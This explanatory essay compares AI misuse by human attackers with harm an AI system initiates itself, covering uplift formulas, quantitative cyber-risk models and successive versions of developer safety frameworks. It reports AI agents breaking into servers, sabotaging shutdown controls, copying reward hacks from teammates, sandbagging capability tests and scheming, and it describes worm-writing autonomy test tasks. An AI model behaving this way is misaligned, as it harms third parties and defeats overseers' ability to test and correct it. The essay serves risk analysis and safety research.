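# AI-initiated harm and the limits of the human-attacker model of AI misuse

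## How AI misuse risk came to be measured against a human attacker

In writing on AI risk, misuse means harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. A fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it write convincing emails, and a terrorist would misuse one by planning the release of a pathogen with it. Developers of the most capable models test for the more serious cases, and much of that testing measures how much a model helps malicious people do what they could not otherwise do. These tests rely on a threat model, the human-attacker template, in which a person or group intends harm and an AI serves as their tool.

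The human-attacker model of AI misuse is older than modern AI. It comes from security planning, particularly against terrorists who might acquire weapons of mass destruction.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how, and what stands in the way. For deliberate harm, analysts commonly begin with the actor's intent (the wish to do it), capability (the skill, money and materials) and opportunity (a poorly defended target within reach). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) standardised much of this vocabulary in its *Risk Lexicon*, which defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. An adversary is a threat only if it has both the intent and the capability to do harm. A party with both is usually called a threat actor.

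American officials tend to say "vulnerability" or "exposure" where others say "opportunity." According to *Danger Zone*, a survey of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the Biden administration's main counterterrorism strategy treated risk as a function of terrorists' intent and capability, targets' exposure or vulnerability, and host governments' willingness and ability to act.

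In an example from the DHS lexicon, there is a 5% chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10% chance that guards fail to stop it, and a 30% chance that security equipment then fails as well. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. The first number reflects the actor's intent and capability, and the other two reflect the weakness of the defences. Because the terms multiply, a group that strongly wants to kill but doesn't know how adds almost nothing to the total risk until something supplies the missing skill.

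Terrorism with biological and chemical weapons seemed to fit that description. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces today's rules for managing biological risk partly to the attacks of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a US Army microbiologist, who had training that most would-be attackers lack. These cases suggest that few people have both the wish and the skill to carry out a biological attack. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

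After 2001, the standard case became a small group with intent but little skill, and much of the protective work consisted of keeping materials, equipment and know-how away from such groups. The potential harm justified attention even to unlikely plots. *Danger Zone* describes a US Defense Department method that scores probability and consequence from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. The September 11 attacks rate a 3 for consequence, and only an existential threat, such as a large attack with weapons of mass destruction, rates a 4. Such an attack in the lowest probability band therefore scores 4 overall, the same as a minor attack in the highest band.

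Biosecurity specialists called one part of the worry the "information access" threat model, in which gaining knowledge makes a malicious person more able to attack. This model already covers a chatbot that answers technical questions.

### The template passes into AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) did more than any other document to set out the subject for AI. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford and had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI. It considered only scenarios in which an individual or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It expected AI to lower the cost of attacks that had required human labour and expertise, and so to let more people carry them out. The report did not claim that human malice was the only source of danger. It left unintended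 harm to the separate field of AI safety, and it set aside dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as a race that leads competitors to skimp on safety, while calling those dangers real and urgent.

Two of those authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, September 2023) tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities and named two sources of catastrophe. One was misuse, which Anthropic expected first from "non-state attackers" such as terrorist and hacker groups. It proposed to measure this risk against what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks, and suggested a controlled experiment comparing the success of people with and without the model, all about as expert as real threat actors. The other was "autonomy and replication",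 the prospect of systems that spread and act against their designers' wishes "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". Anthropic's test for this was a list of tasks with a pass mark of 50% and no human comparison group.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded a model's danger in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons largely by whom it could help. A model rated low if it was no more useful than textbooks and search engines, medium if it gave existing experts meaningful help, high if it let someone with an introductory university course make a weapon, and critical if it let anyone do so. A model could also rate critical if it could complete the whole engineering of such a weapon without human intervention, but OpenAI explained its concern there by the scale of the attacks this would make possible. Model autonomy had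 its own category. OpenAI's first reason for tracking it was again that it "enables actors to run scaled misuse", and its second was that the model itself could escape control.

Both companies recognized the danger of AI-initiated harm from the start. They gave it its own heading and a different kind of test, and used the comparison between people only for misuse. Both have since revised their documents, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

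### Uplift and baseline

Such comparisons estimate uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a human's ability to cause harm. The baseline is the same human's ability without the system.

In a hypothetical example, a person with school biology wants to grow a dangerous bacterium, which takes ten steps. The person can complete two steps with a search engine and some textbooks, and five with a chatbot as well. The person without the chatbot is the baseline, and the three extra steps are the uplift. If the person could have completed all five steps without the chatbot, the uplift would be zero, however alarming the chatbot's answers looked.

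Leaving out the baseline is an easy mistake. Peppin and colleagues describe an early experiment in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but the experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show what the chatbots had added. The choice of baseline is also partly a matter of policy. Anthropic's first policy excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, since otherwise each developer could cite a rival's dangerous model to argue that its own made little difference.

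The definition has stayed much the same as models have improved. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. They want experiments to include a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, mainly to check whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's work. Their extreme case is a novice who could not synthesise a virus unaided but can with AI, which they describe as "transforming an otherwise incapable actor into a viable threat". In the DHS vocabulary, this turns an adversary into a threat by adding capability to existing intent.

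In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) write that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the model and also on the skills, resources and intentions of threat actors, which are hard to find out. To assess that likelihood, they propose that researchers ask three questions in order, all of which assume a user with a purpose: whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether people use it that way in practice.

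### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this division and argued that it was incomplete. They describe misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malicious use as the clearest case. Accident risk covers harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, and their standard example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

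They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's circumstances in ways that can lead to harm, even if nobody misuses anything and every system works as designed. Some historians think Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Similarly, an AI that made missile submarines easier to track might give nuclear powers a reason to strike early in a crisis.

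The division matters because it affects where people look for remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that preventing misuse means trying to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while preventing accidents means looking for a more patient, competent or careful engineer. With structural risk, changing any one person's conduct may barely reduce the danger. Real cases can fit more than one category. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers under pressure to make the vehicle look good had switched off its emergency braking.

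Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues or is willing to do and what its developers or users intend. When AI harms are divided into misuse and accidents, misalignment counts as an accident because the behaviour is unintended. But it fits that category poorly, and neither a malicious individual nor a careless engineer is a good model for it. A vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian has made an error of perception, whereas a misaligned system may perceive its situation correctly and competently do something nobody wanted.

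### Who set the goal, who chose the act, who intended the harm

Part of the difficulty is that the word "misuse" implies a single answer to three questions: who set the goal, who chose the harmful act, and who intended the harm. In the classic case of a terrorist using a chatbot, the answer to all three is the terrorist, so there is no need to separate them. The answers can differ when the system is an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself using software tools.

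| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the harmful act? | Did a human intend the harm? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist follows a model's advice on making a pathogen | Human | Human | Yes | Misuse |
| A criminal orders an agent to extort money and leaves the victims and methods to it | Human | AI, within the criminal's orders | Yes | Misuse |
| A self-driving car fails to see a pedestrian | Human | Nobody | No | Accident |
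| An agent with an ordinary office task breaks into another firm's server to finish it | Human | AI | No | AI-initiated harm |
| An AI that has come to resist shutdown sabotages the controls that could stop it | AI | AI | No | AI-initiated harm |

AI-initiated harm is harm from an action that the AI system chose and that no human sought or instructed, whether or not a human set the wider task. "Chose" means only that the system selected this action when others were open to it, so the definition does not require malice, consciousness or a settled view on whether a machine can intend things. The term covers an AI with goals of its own, a case familiar from fiction and much of the older literature on AI risk. It also covers an AI that does harm while pursuing an assignment. The agent in the fourth row, for example, may have no aim beyond the one given by its principal, the person or organisation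 on whose behalf it acts.

An outsider who hijacks a company's agent and turns it against the company is committing misuse, because a human sought the harm, even though the agent's own principal did not. Negligence is harder to classify. A developer who releases an agent known to take reckless shortcuts has not intended the resulting damage, but may well deserve blame for it. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing. Harm can likewise be AI-initiated and still be some human's fault. The distinction between misuse and AI-initiated harm is also unclear when an agent has permission for a type of action and applies it to a target that nobody had in mind.

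The older security vocabulary has no obvious place for such cases. DHS divided risks into adaptive ones, which humans cause on purpose, and non-adaptive ones, which come from natural and technological hazards such as storms and leaking storage tanks. Terrorism is adaptive because terrorists change their plans when they meet a new defence. An AI agent that tries another route when its first is blocked also adapts, but it is a technological hazard.

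An uplift estimate measures the difference a model makes to a person who wants to do harm. When no such person exists, can the method be adapted, perhaps by putting the AI in the attacker's place, or do AI-initiated harms need other measurements as well?

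## What an uplift estimate assumes, and what fails when the AI is the actor

To estimate the risk from human attackers, analysts usually multiply four numbers: how many people attempt a given kind of attack, how often each of them tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success causes. In symbols,

R = N × a × p × D

where N is the number of actors, a the attempts per actor, p the probability of success and D the damage per success. The analyst works out R once for a world without AI and again for attackers who have an AI system to help them. Uplift is the gap between the two results, expressed either as a difference (the added risk) or as a ratio (how many times larger the risk becomes).

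### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to estimate all four numbers. Its method has six steps.

The researchers first chose nine scenarios from the hundreds of possible combinations of types of attacker, target and technique. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's hackers stealing secrets. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a representative sample of cybercrime.

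Next they built a model of each scenario from the four numbers. They split the probability of success, p, into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and doing the damage. In the model, an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so p is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the one before.

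In the third step, the researchers set the baseline using threat reports, case studies and expert review. Most of their statistics came from before attackers widely used AI. They then chose two benchmarks to indicate what an AI system can do. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for a model to find, exploit or repair.

For the fifth step, the researchers asked what each number in the formula would become if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew random values from the ranges the experts had given and multiplied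 them to produce a spread of expected yearly losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline, and losses from amateur phishing rose the most. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. Part of the fall also looks like an artefact, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario that humans also assessed, they predicted much larger increases, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

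In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a general version of the method. They define risk as the frequency of events that start a harmful sequence, times the probability that the sequence runs to its end, times the resulting harm. For misuse, they further split the frequency into actors and attempts. They expect the method to work for loss of control as well, because that risk also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. But they say that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline.

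### Copies in place of a population

With human attackers, N is a head count. Officials may know it only roughly, but it usually changes slowly. Each attacker has their own history, skills and reasons for attacking, so one attacker's conduct is weak evidence of what another will do.

An AI system has no such population, because a developer trains one model and customers run it millions of times. Every run uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that govern how the model responds, so a disposition in one run is present in all of them, although it may appear only under some instructions or in some surroundings. The number of runs depends on how much computing power people devote to the model, so it can double in a month. If nobody else has the weights, the developer can also end all the runs by withdrawing the model, whereas no police force can shut down every ransomware gang.

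Shared weights help safety testing, because ten thousand test runs are direct evidence about the ten million that customers will start later. But they also mean that any flaw from training is present in every copy.

### Intent as a product of training

An uplift estimate for human attackers assumes that some people would want to attack even without AI. People extorted money from hospitals before chatbots existed, and an analyst can estimate the rate of such attacks from past incidents. AI may tempt more people to try, or let each of them try more often. Murray and colleagues allow for both effects, but treat them as adjustments to an existing rate.

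For an AI actor, the corresponding quantity is propensity, or how often the model takes a harmful action when it can. Propensity comes from training and varies with the situation, so it has no natural background level. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models on 1,200 agent tasks, varying the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints on the agent, and whether an unsafe action was available. It recorded no loss of control when no unsafe action was available. When one was available, it recorded loss of control in about 9% of runs with the constraints intact and about 55% with them weakened. Pressure made only a modest difference. How often the same models attempted harm therefore depended largely on the task setup.

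Such rates are also hard to put into the formula. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually report the share of runs that end badly within a fixed number of steps. One agent might try a forbidden action fifty times before getting past a weak barrier, while another meets no barrier and succeeds on its first try. Each run counts as one failure, even though the first agent attempts the action far more often and the second is far more likely to succeed on each attempt. An analyst therefore cannot recover separate values for a and p from the score.

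In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure motive in the model itself. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, much as a security analyst multiplies intent, capability and opportunity. Across the models, the product correlated at 0.84 with failure rates in 400 simulated cases. The researchers built the cases from the same factors they scored, so the correlation mainly shows that short tests can predict behaviour in longer simulations, and is weaker evidence about behaviour outside them. Capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers link to differences in how the two models evaded monitoring.

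### Attempts that depend on one another

Multiplying actors by attempts gives the right average even if the attempts influence each other, but analysts often also assume that the attempts are independent. That assumption is only roughly true of people, who copy one another's methods and join gangs, and it may be much less true of AI agents that share weights and work from shared records.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Among those that saw a shared record of a teammate cheating and the system accepting the result, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat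 and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating on a test is very different from attacking a power station, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the weights stayed the same throughout, so the rate for an agent working alone would have been a very poor predictor of how agents behaved in a team.

### Limits of time, attention and coordination

The formula can leave some limits unstated when the attacker is human, because people sleep, lose interest, quarrel with accomplices and worry about prison. In Murray and colleagues' models, the number of attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that attackers who strike more often are more likely to attract the police, and that many lack the infrastructure for more frequent attacks.

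AI agents do not get tired or fear arrest, and an operator can start thousands of copies at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that merely automating today's human abilities, and running them at much larger scale and speed, could achieve things qualitatively beyond people. AI agents have other limits, which include the computing power and permissions people give them, the chance that a monitor stops them, and the lack of a body. Developers and customers largely control these limits, so past crime is a poor basis for estimating them.

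The probability of success, p, changes as well. A criminal who attacks a company from outside must first break in, and that difficulty lowers p. A coding agent that the company has installed may already be inside the network, with passwords and permission to change files. An agent with this access is nearly certain to complete the first stage of the attack, regardless of how often human hackers do.

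### The missing baseline

A greater difficulty is that uplift estimates compare an actor with AI to the same actor without it. If the AI is the actor, removing it leaves nobody to carry out the attack, so the baseline risk is zero. Uplift measured as a difference then equals the whole risk, and uplift measured as a ratio is undefined because the baseline is the denominator.

Murray and colleagues came close to this problem when they considered amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. They assumed that no such attacks happen at present, so the baseline number of actors and the baseline number of attempts would both be zero. They describe choosing realistic absolute values for those terms as a different challenge from estimating how much an existing value changes. Researchers could at least count amateur hackers and ask them what they want, but they can't do even that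 with an AI actor before someone builds the model.

The method for working out which of the four numbers matters most also fails when the baseline is zero. It compares the logarithms of the ratios by which each number rises or falls, and a number that starts at zero has no such ratio.

The ratio is useful with human attackers because it can be estimated without some of the numbers that are hardest to find. If AI changes only the probability of success, the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage are the same with and without AI, so they cancel out. Under that assumption, if an experiment with volunteers finds that a model doubles a novice's chance of success, the risk from novices also doubles, however many malicious novices there are. When the AI is the actor, none of these terms cancel, so the analyst needs the actual number of runs and the rate of harmful attempts, and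 that rate may be too low to observe directly.

The zero baseline also rules out the common defence that a chatbot's advice adds little risk because the same information is in textbooks. That argument is reasonable for misuse, but it fails when the AI is the actor because a textbook cannot carry out an attack by itself. An analyst could use another baseline, such as an older model or a human employee doing the same job, but the result would no longer be uplift in the usual sense.

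### A worked example

Suppose that 200 people each attempt a certain kind of attack once in a year. Without AI, each has a 0.5% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.005, or 1. With AI, the chance rises to 1% and the expected number to 2. The uplift is one extra expected success, or a doubling. The expected number would also double if there were 2,000 attackers.

Now suppose people run an AI model 10 million times in the same year for ordinary purposes. In one run in a million, it attempts a comparable attack that nobody asked for, and 5% of these attempts succeed. That gives 10 attempts and 0.5 expected successes. The baseline is zero, so the added risk and the total risk are both 0.5, and the ratio of total risk to baseline is undefined. A study of how much the model helps human attackers would not count any of this risk.

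These figures treat the ten attempts as independent accidents. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that training has given the model a dangerous disposition, which leads it to attempt the attack in one run in 10,000, and that otherwise it never attempts the attack. If the model has the disposition, 10 million runs produce about 1,000 attempts and 50 successes. The average number of successes is again 0.5 (1% of 50), but the actual number for the year is either about 50 or zero.

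| Invented case | Attempts in a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people without AI | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 200 people with AI | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| AI acts, runs independent | About 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| AI acts, runs share a disposition | About 1,000, or none | 0.5 | 1% |

The two AI cases have the same expected number of successes, but they call for different preparations. If the attempts are independent, the likely outcomes are zero, one or perhaps two successes, and emergency services can deal with them one at a time. Fifty attacks in the same year, perhaps in the same week, could overwhelm those services. Damage per success would then rise with the number of successes, so multiplying the average number of successes by the average damage would understate the loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which captures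 uncertainty about the average better than rare catastrophes, and recommend modelling these separately.

Testing also works differently in the two AI cases. If harmful attempts are independent, one-in-a-million events, a developer who runs the model 30,000 times has only about a 3% chance of seeing any. If the model has the dangerous disposition, the same test has a 95% chance of exposing it. A clean result would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected number of successes from 0.5 to about 0.025. So a shared disposition makes the worst outcome much worse but is easier to find beforehand. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises tests might not.

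It is sometimes possible to estimate behaviour that is too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of a small set of queries would produce an unwanted response. They found that the highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. They also applied the method to power-seeking actions by models. To find the chance of at least one bad response, they subtract from 1 the probability that every query passes safely. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of a bad response to each query, this is

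1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The method assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Agents that have been working for days, or reading each other's output, may easily break that assumption.

### Is capability the same whoever uses it?

A defender of existing practice could reply that most of this matters little if the model lacks the dangerous capability. A model that can write malicious software has that ability whether the idea came from a criminal or from the model itself. On this view, tests of dangerous capability already cover AI-initiated harm, even if their designers had human attackers in mind.

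The argument is sound for models that lack the capability, because if p is close to zero, even a high propensity multiplied by p is close to zero. Researchers call this an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes it as showing that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it had enough motivation and nothing else stood in its way. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) recommend using existing tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and persuasion to judge the danger from scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They add that a scheming AI could do harm through capabilities that tests for misuse do not usually cover.

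Inability arguments assume that the model does its best in the test. That is reasonable when the worry is a human attacker, since the model has no stake in the result, but less so when the worry is the model itself, which might underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that hidden capability would make the estimates from every risk model that relies on the tests too low at once, and that the chance of such hiding could come to matter more than every other number in the calculation.

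The uplift a model gives people can also differ from what it can do alone. A model exactly as good at hacking as an average professional criminal may do little to raise that criminal's chance of success, so a study of professionals could find almost no uplift. Yet if the model sometimes attacked on its own initiative, each such run would add a competent attacker. Conversely, a model may greatly help a novice with laboratory work but be unable to do any of it alone, because the novice does the physical work. Capability tests can account for this difference if they measure what the model can do unaided separately from what a person can do with its help.

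Once a model has a dangerous capability, its capability score is little further help in estimating the risk. In the worked example, the human attackers and the AI attempt the same kind of attack, but no capability test could show whether the model attempts it once in a million runs or once in ten thousand, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from propensity.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

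In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) drew on research he had done at OpenAI to propose abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI moves from chatbots to agents, a person who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to go and do something harmful by itself. That process and one an agent starts on its own initiative will be "identical in many ways except for the very first bit".

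Ngo argued that the technical work on misalignment and misuse overlaps. Developers need to monitor agents for misalignment and users for misuse, and much of the tooling is the same. A model that suddenly starts misbehaving because of a hidden goal poses a similar problem to one that an outsider has secretly trained to misbehave on a signal. Secret messages that one AI uses to get another to do harm resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's restrictions.

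Ngo also thought the distinction unhelpful for policy, because each category contains very different threats. Terrorists and governments could both misuse AI to make biological weapons, but keeping powerful models from the public may hinder terrorists while doing little to stop a government that has its own models. A misaligned AI on an isolated server is also a different problem from one that works throughout an army. Ngo suggested thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to take power illegitimately. He said it usually doesn't matter which members are in charge.

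Others had noticed that the categories don't separate cases neatly. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, found the usual labels of misuse, misalignment and accident less helpful for particular scenarios, such as AI giving some people what they want by using up resources that belong to others or to the future. Shah and colleagues keep the distinction but describe a mixed case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company.

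Recent work also supports Ngo's claim about shared technical methods. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that small additions to a model, trained on texts that set out principles of good conduct, helped protect it against both misuse and misalignment, even though the training included no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Some defences inside the model evidently work whether a harmful plan came from a person or from the model itself. The same is probably true of many defences at the target, such as repairing a vulnerability in a hospital's systems.

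In a risk estimate, though, Ngo's "very first bit" determines how many attempts there are. In misuse, that number depends on how many malicious people get access to the model, and closing their accounts reduces it. In AI-initiated harm, it depends on the model's propensity and on how many times people run it, including people with honest purposes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise separates misuse from misalignment, while allowing that one disaster may involve both. Merging the two would combine rates with different causes and remedies.

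Ngo's replacement category also leaves out an agent that breaks into another firm's server to finish an office task. Such an agent is not trying to take power and need not belong to a coalition, so counting criminals or looking for conspiracies will not reveal it.

The distinction also matters for safeguards, and Shah and colleagues divide risks by the defences they need. Against misuse, they recommend training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for users who try to reach dangerous capabilities, limiting those capabilities to vetted customers, and protecting the weights from theft. Refusal training mainly teaches the model how to respond to a bad request, and the other measures assume a hostile user and a model that will comply if the user gets through. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues add protections that treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting what it may access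 and monitoring what it does.

The risk formula reflects the same assumption. Murray and colleagues suggest that it could account for safeguards with an extra factor, the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities. They left this factor out because determined attackers could mostly get around the safeguards of the time. Perfect safeguards against attackers would reduce the factor, and therefore the estimated risk from misuse, to zero. Those safeguards would not affect the agent in the office, because its user is a vetted customer making an innocent request and the model already has full access to its own capabilities.

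## Who does the harm in company frameworks, official guidance and law

Developers of the most capable models choose their safeguards largely by written rules. Most of these rules are in frameworks that the companies publish, and since 2025 some are in law. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold indicates whether a person does the harm with the model's help or the model does it itself. It often includes a baseline, such as what the same person could have done with the tools of an earlier year. These details affect which tests a company runs and what it must do about a worrying result.

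The best-known thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, and nearly all of them describe help to a person. They therefore reveal little about whether the companies also considered an AI acting by itself. Anthropic's policy is useful for checking this because the company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

### Anthropic's first thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. This definition doesn't mention a human attacker. A model reached ASL-3, the third of the policy's safety levels, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

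The test for self-copying was the more precise of the two. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, which would install a language-model agent on each poorly protected computer it reached. The other three were to plant hidden behaviour in an open-source model, exploit a flaw in a database, and add a feature to ordinary web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

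In 2023, the misuse threshold was vaguer and had no such list. Anthropic was still working out with outside experts "which actors, with what goals" might attempt which attacks, and how large an increase in risk would be unacceptable.

In the autonomy test, however, a human tester still assigned each task, and Anthropic wanted the tested model trained to be as helpful as possible so that it wouldn't refuse. The test could therefore measure whether a model was able to build a worm when told to, but not its propensity to build one unasked.

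Most of the safeguards were also aimed at people. Anthropic expected that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the outside world or get past even simple security measures, so the rules for storing such a model mainly concerned people who might steal its weights. The one exception was a promise to monitor records of internal use for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions" as well as for harmful requests.

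Anthropic left stronger measures against the model itself to the next level, ASL-4, where it imagined a model that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Developers would need positive evidence that such a model would not try to undermine their safety measures or cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic called all of this an early guess.

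### From a threshold to a checkpoint

In October 2024, Anthropic removed self-copying as a trigger for stronger safeguards (ASL-3) and made it a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would get more testing, and the company would speed up its preparations, but no new protections would follow automatically. Anthropic explained in the policy's record of changes that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could do AI research.

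Meanwhile, the weapons threshold became more exact. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic was asking whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold compared what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources", assuming they had money and up to a year but no specialist expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that this was hard to measure.

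When a company measures each model against a baseline fixed in one year, it still counts the help that earlier models gave. If it compared each model only with the one before, the risk could grow a great deal over several releases while every step looked small.

In the same version, Anthropic used a different ability to decide when it had to address harm by the model itself. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher employed remotely at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The choice of a research job makes sense because the worry was sabotage from inside, and a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with it. Weapons knowledge alone, at any level, would not have triggered this requirement. The policy's background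 section also gave an AI that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk for which Anthropic expected to refine the framework.

The weapons rules in Anthropic's safety policy took effect first, when the company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic later described the part of these protections that governs use of the model as primarily about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had until then taken effect mainly against serious misuse by humans. Its commitments on risks that start with the model's own behaviour did not yet apply, because no model had crossed the threshold for them.

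Bowman and colleagues prepared a trial version of the affirmative case anyway, mostly about Claude Opus 4. They concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the model would act by itself in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They knew of no complete document of this kind from another leading developer. Two years after the first policy, Anthropic had working defences against people who wanted help with a weapon, but its argument that its own models were not a danger was still a trial version.

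The research threshold soon became difficult to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. When it released Opus 4.5, the company had already promised to write a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it was assessing misalignment before its policy required it to. It replaced the whole policy later in February 2026.

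### Version 3.4

The current structure dates from that rewrite. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out what any leading developer should be able to argue and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do.

| Threshold | Who does the harm | Baseline | What a developer should argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | None stated | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
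| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A well-resourced team | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system | None | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Users, company insiders or the AI system | For the pace of AI progress, the time before AI contributed much to it | Neither people using the model nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

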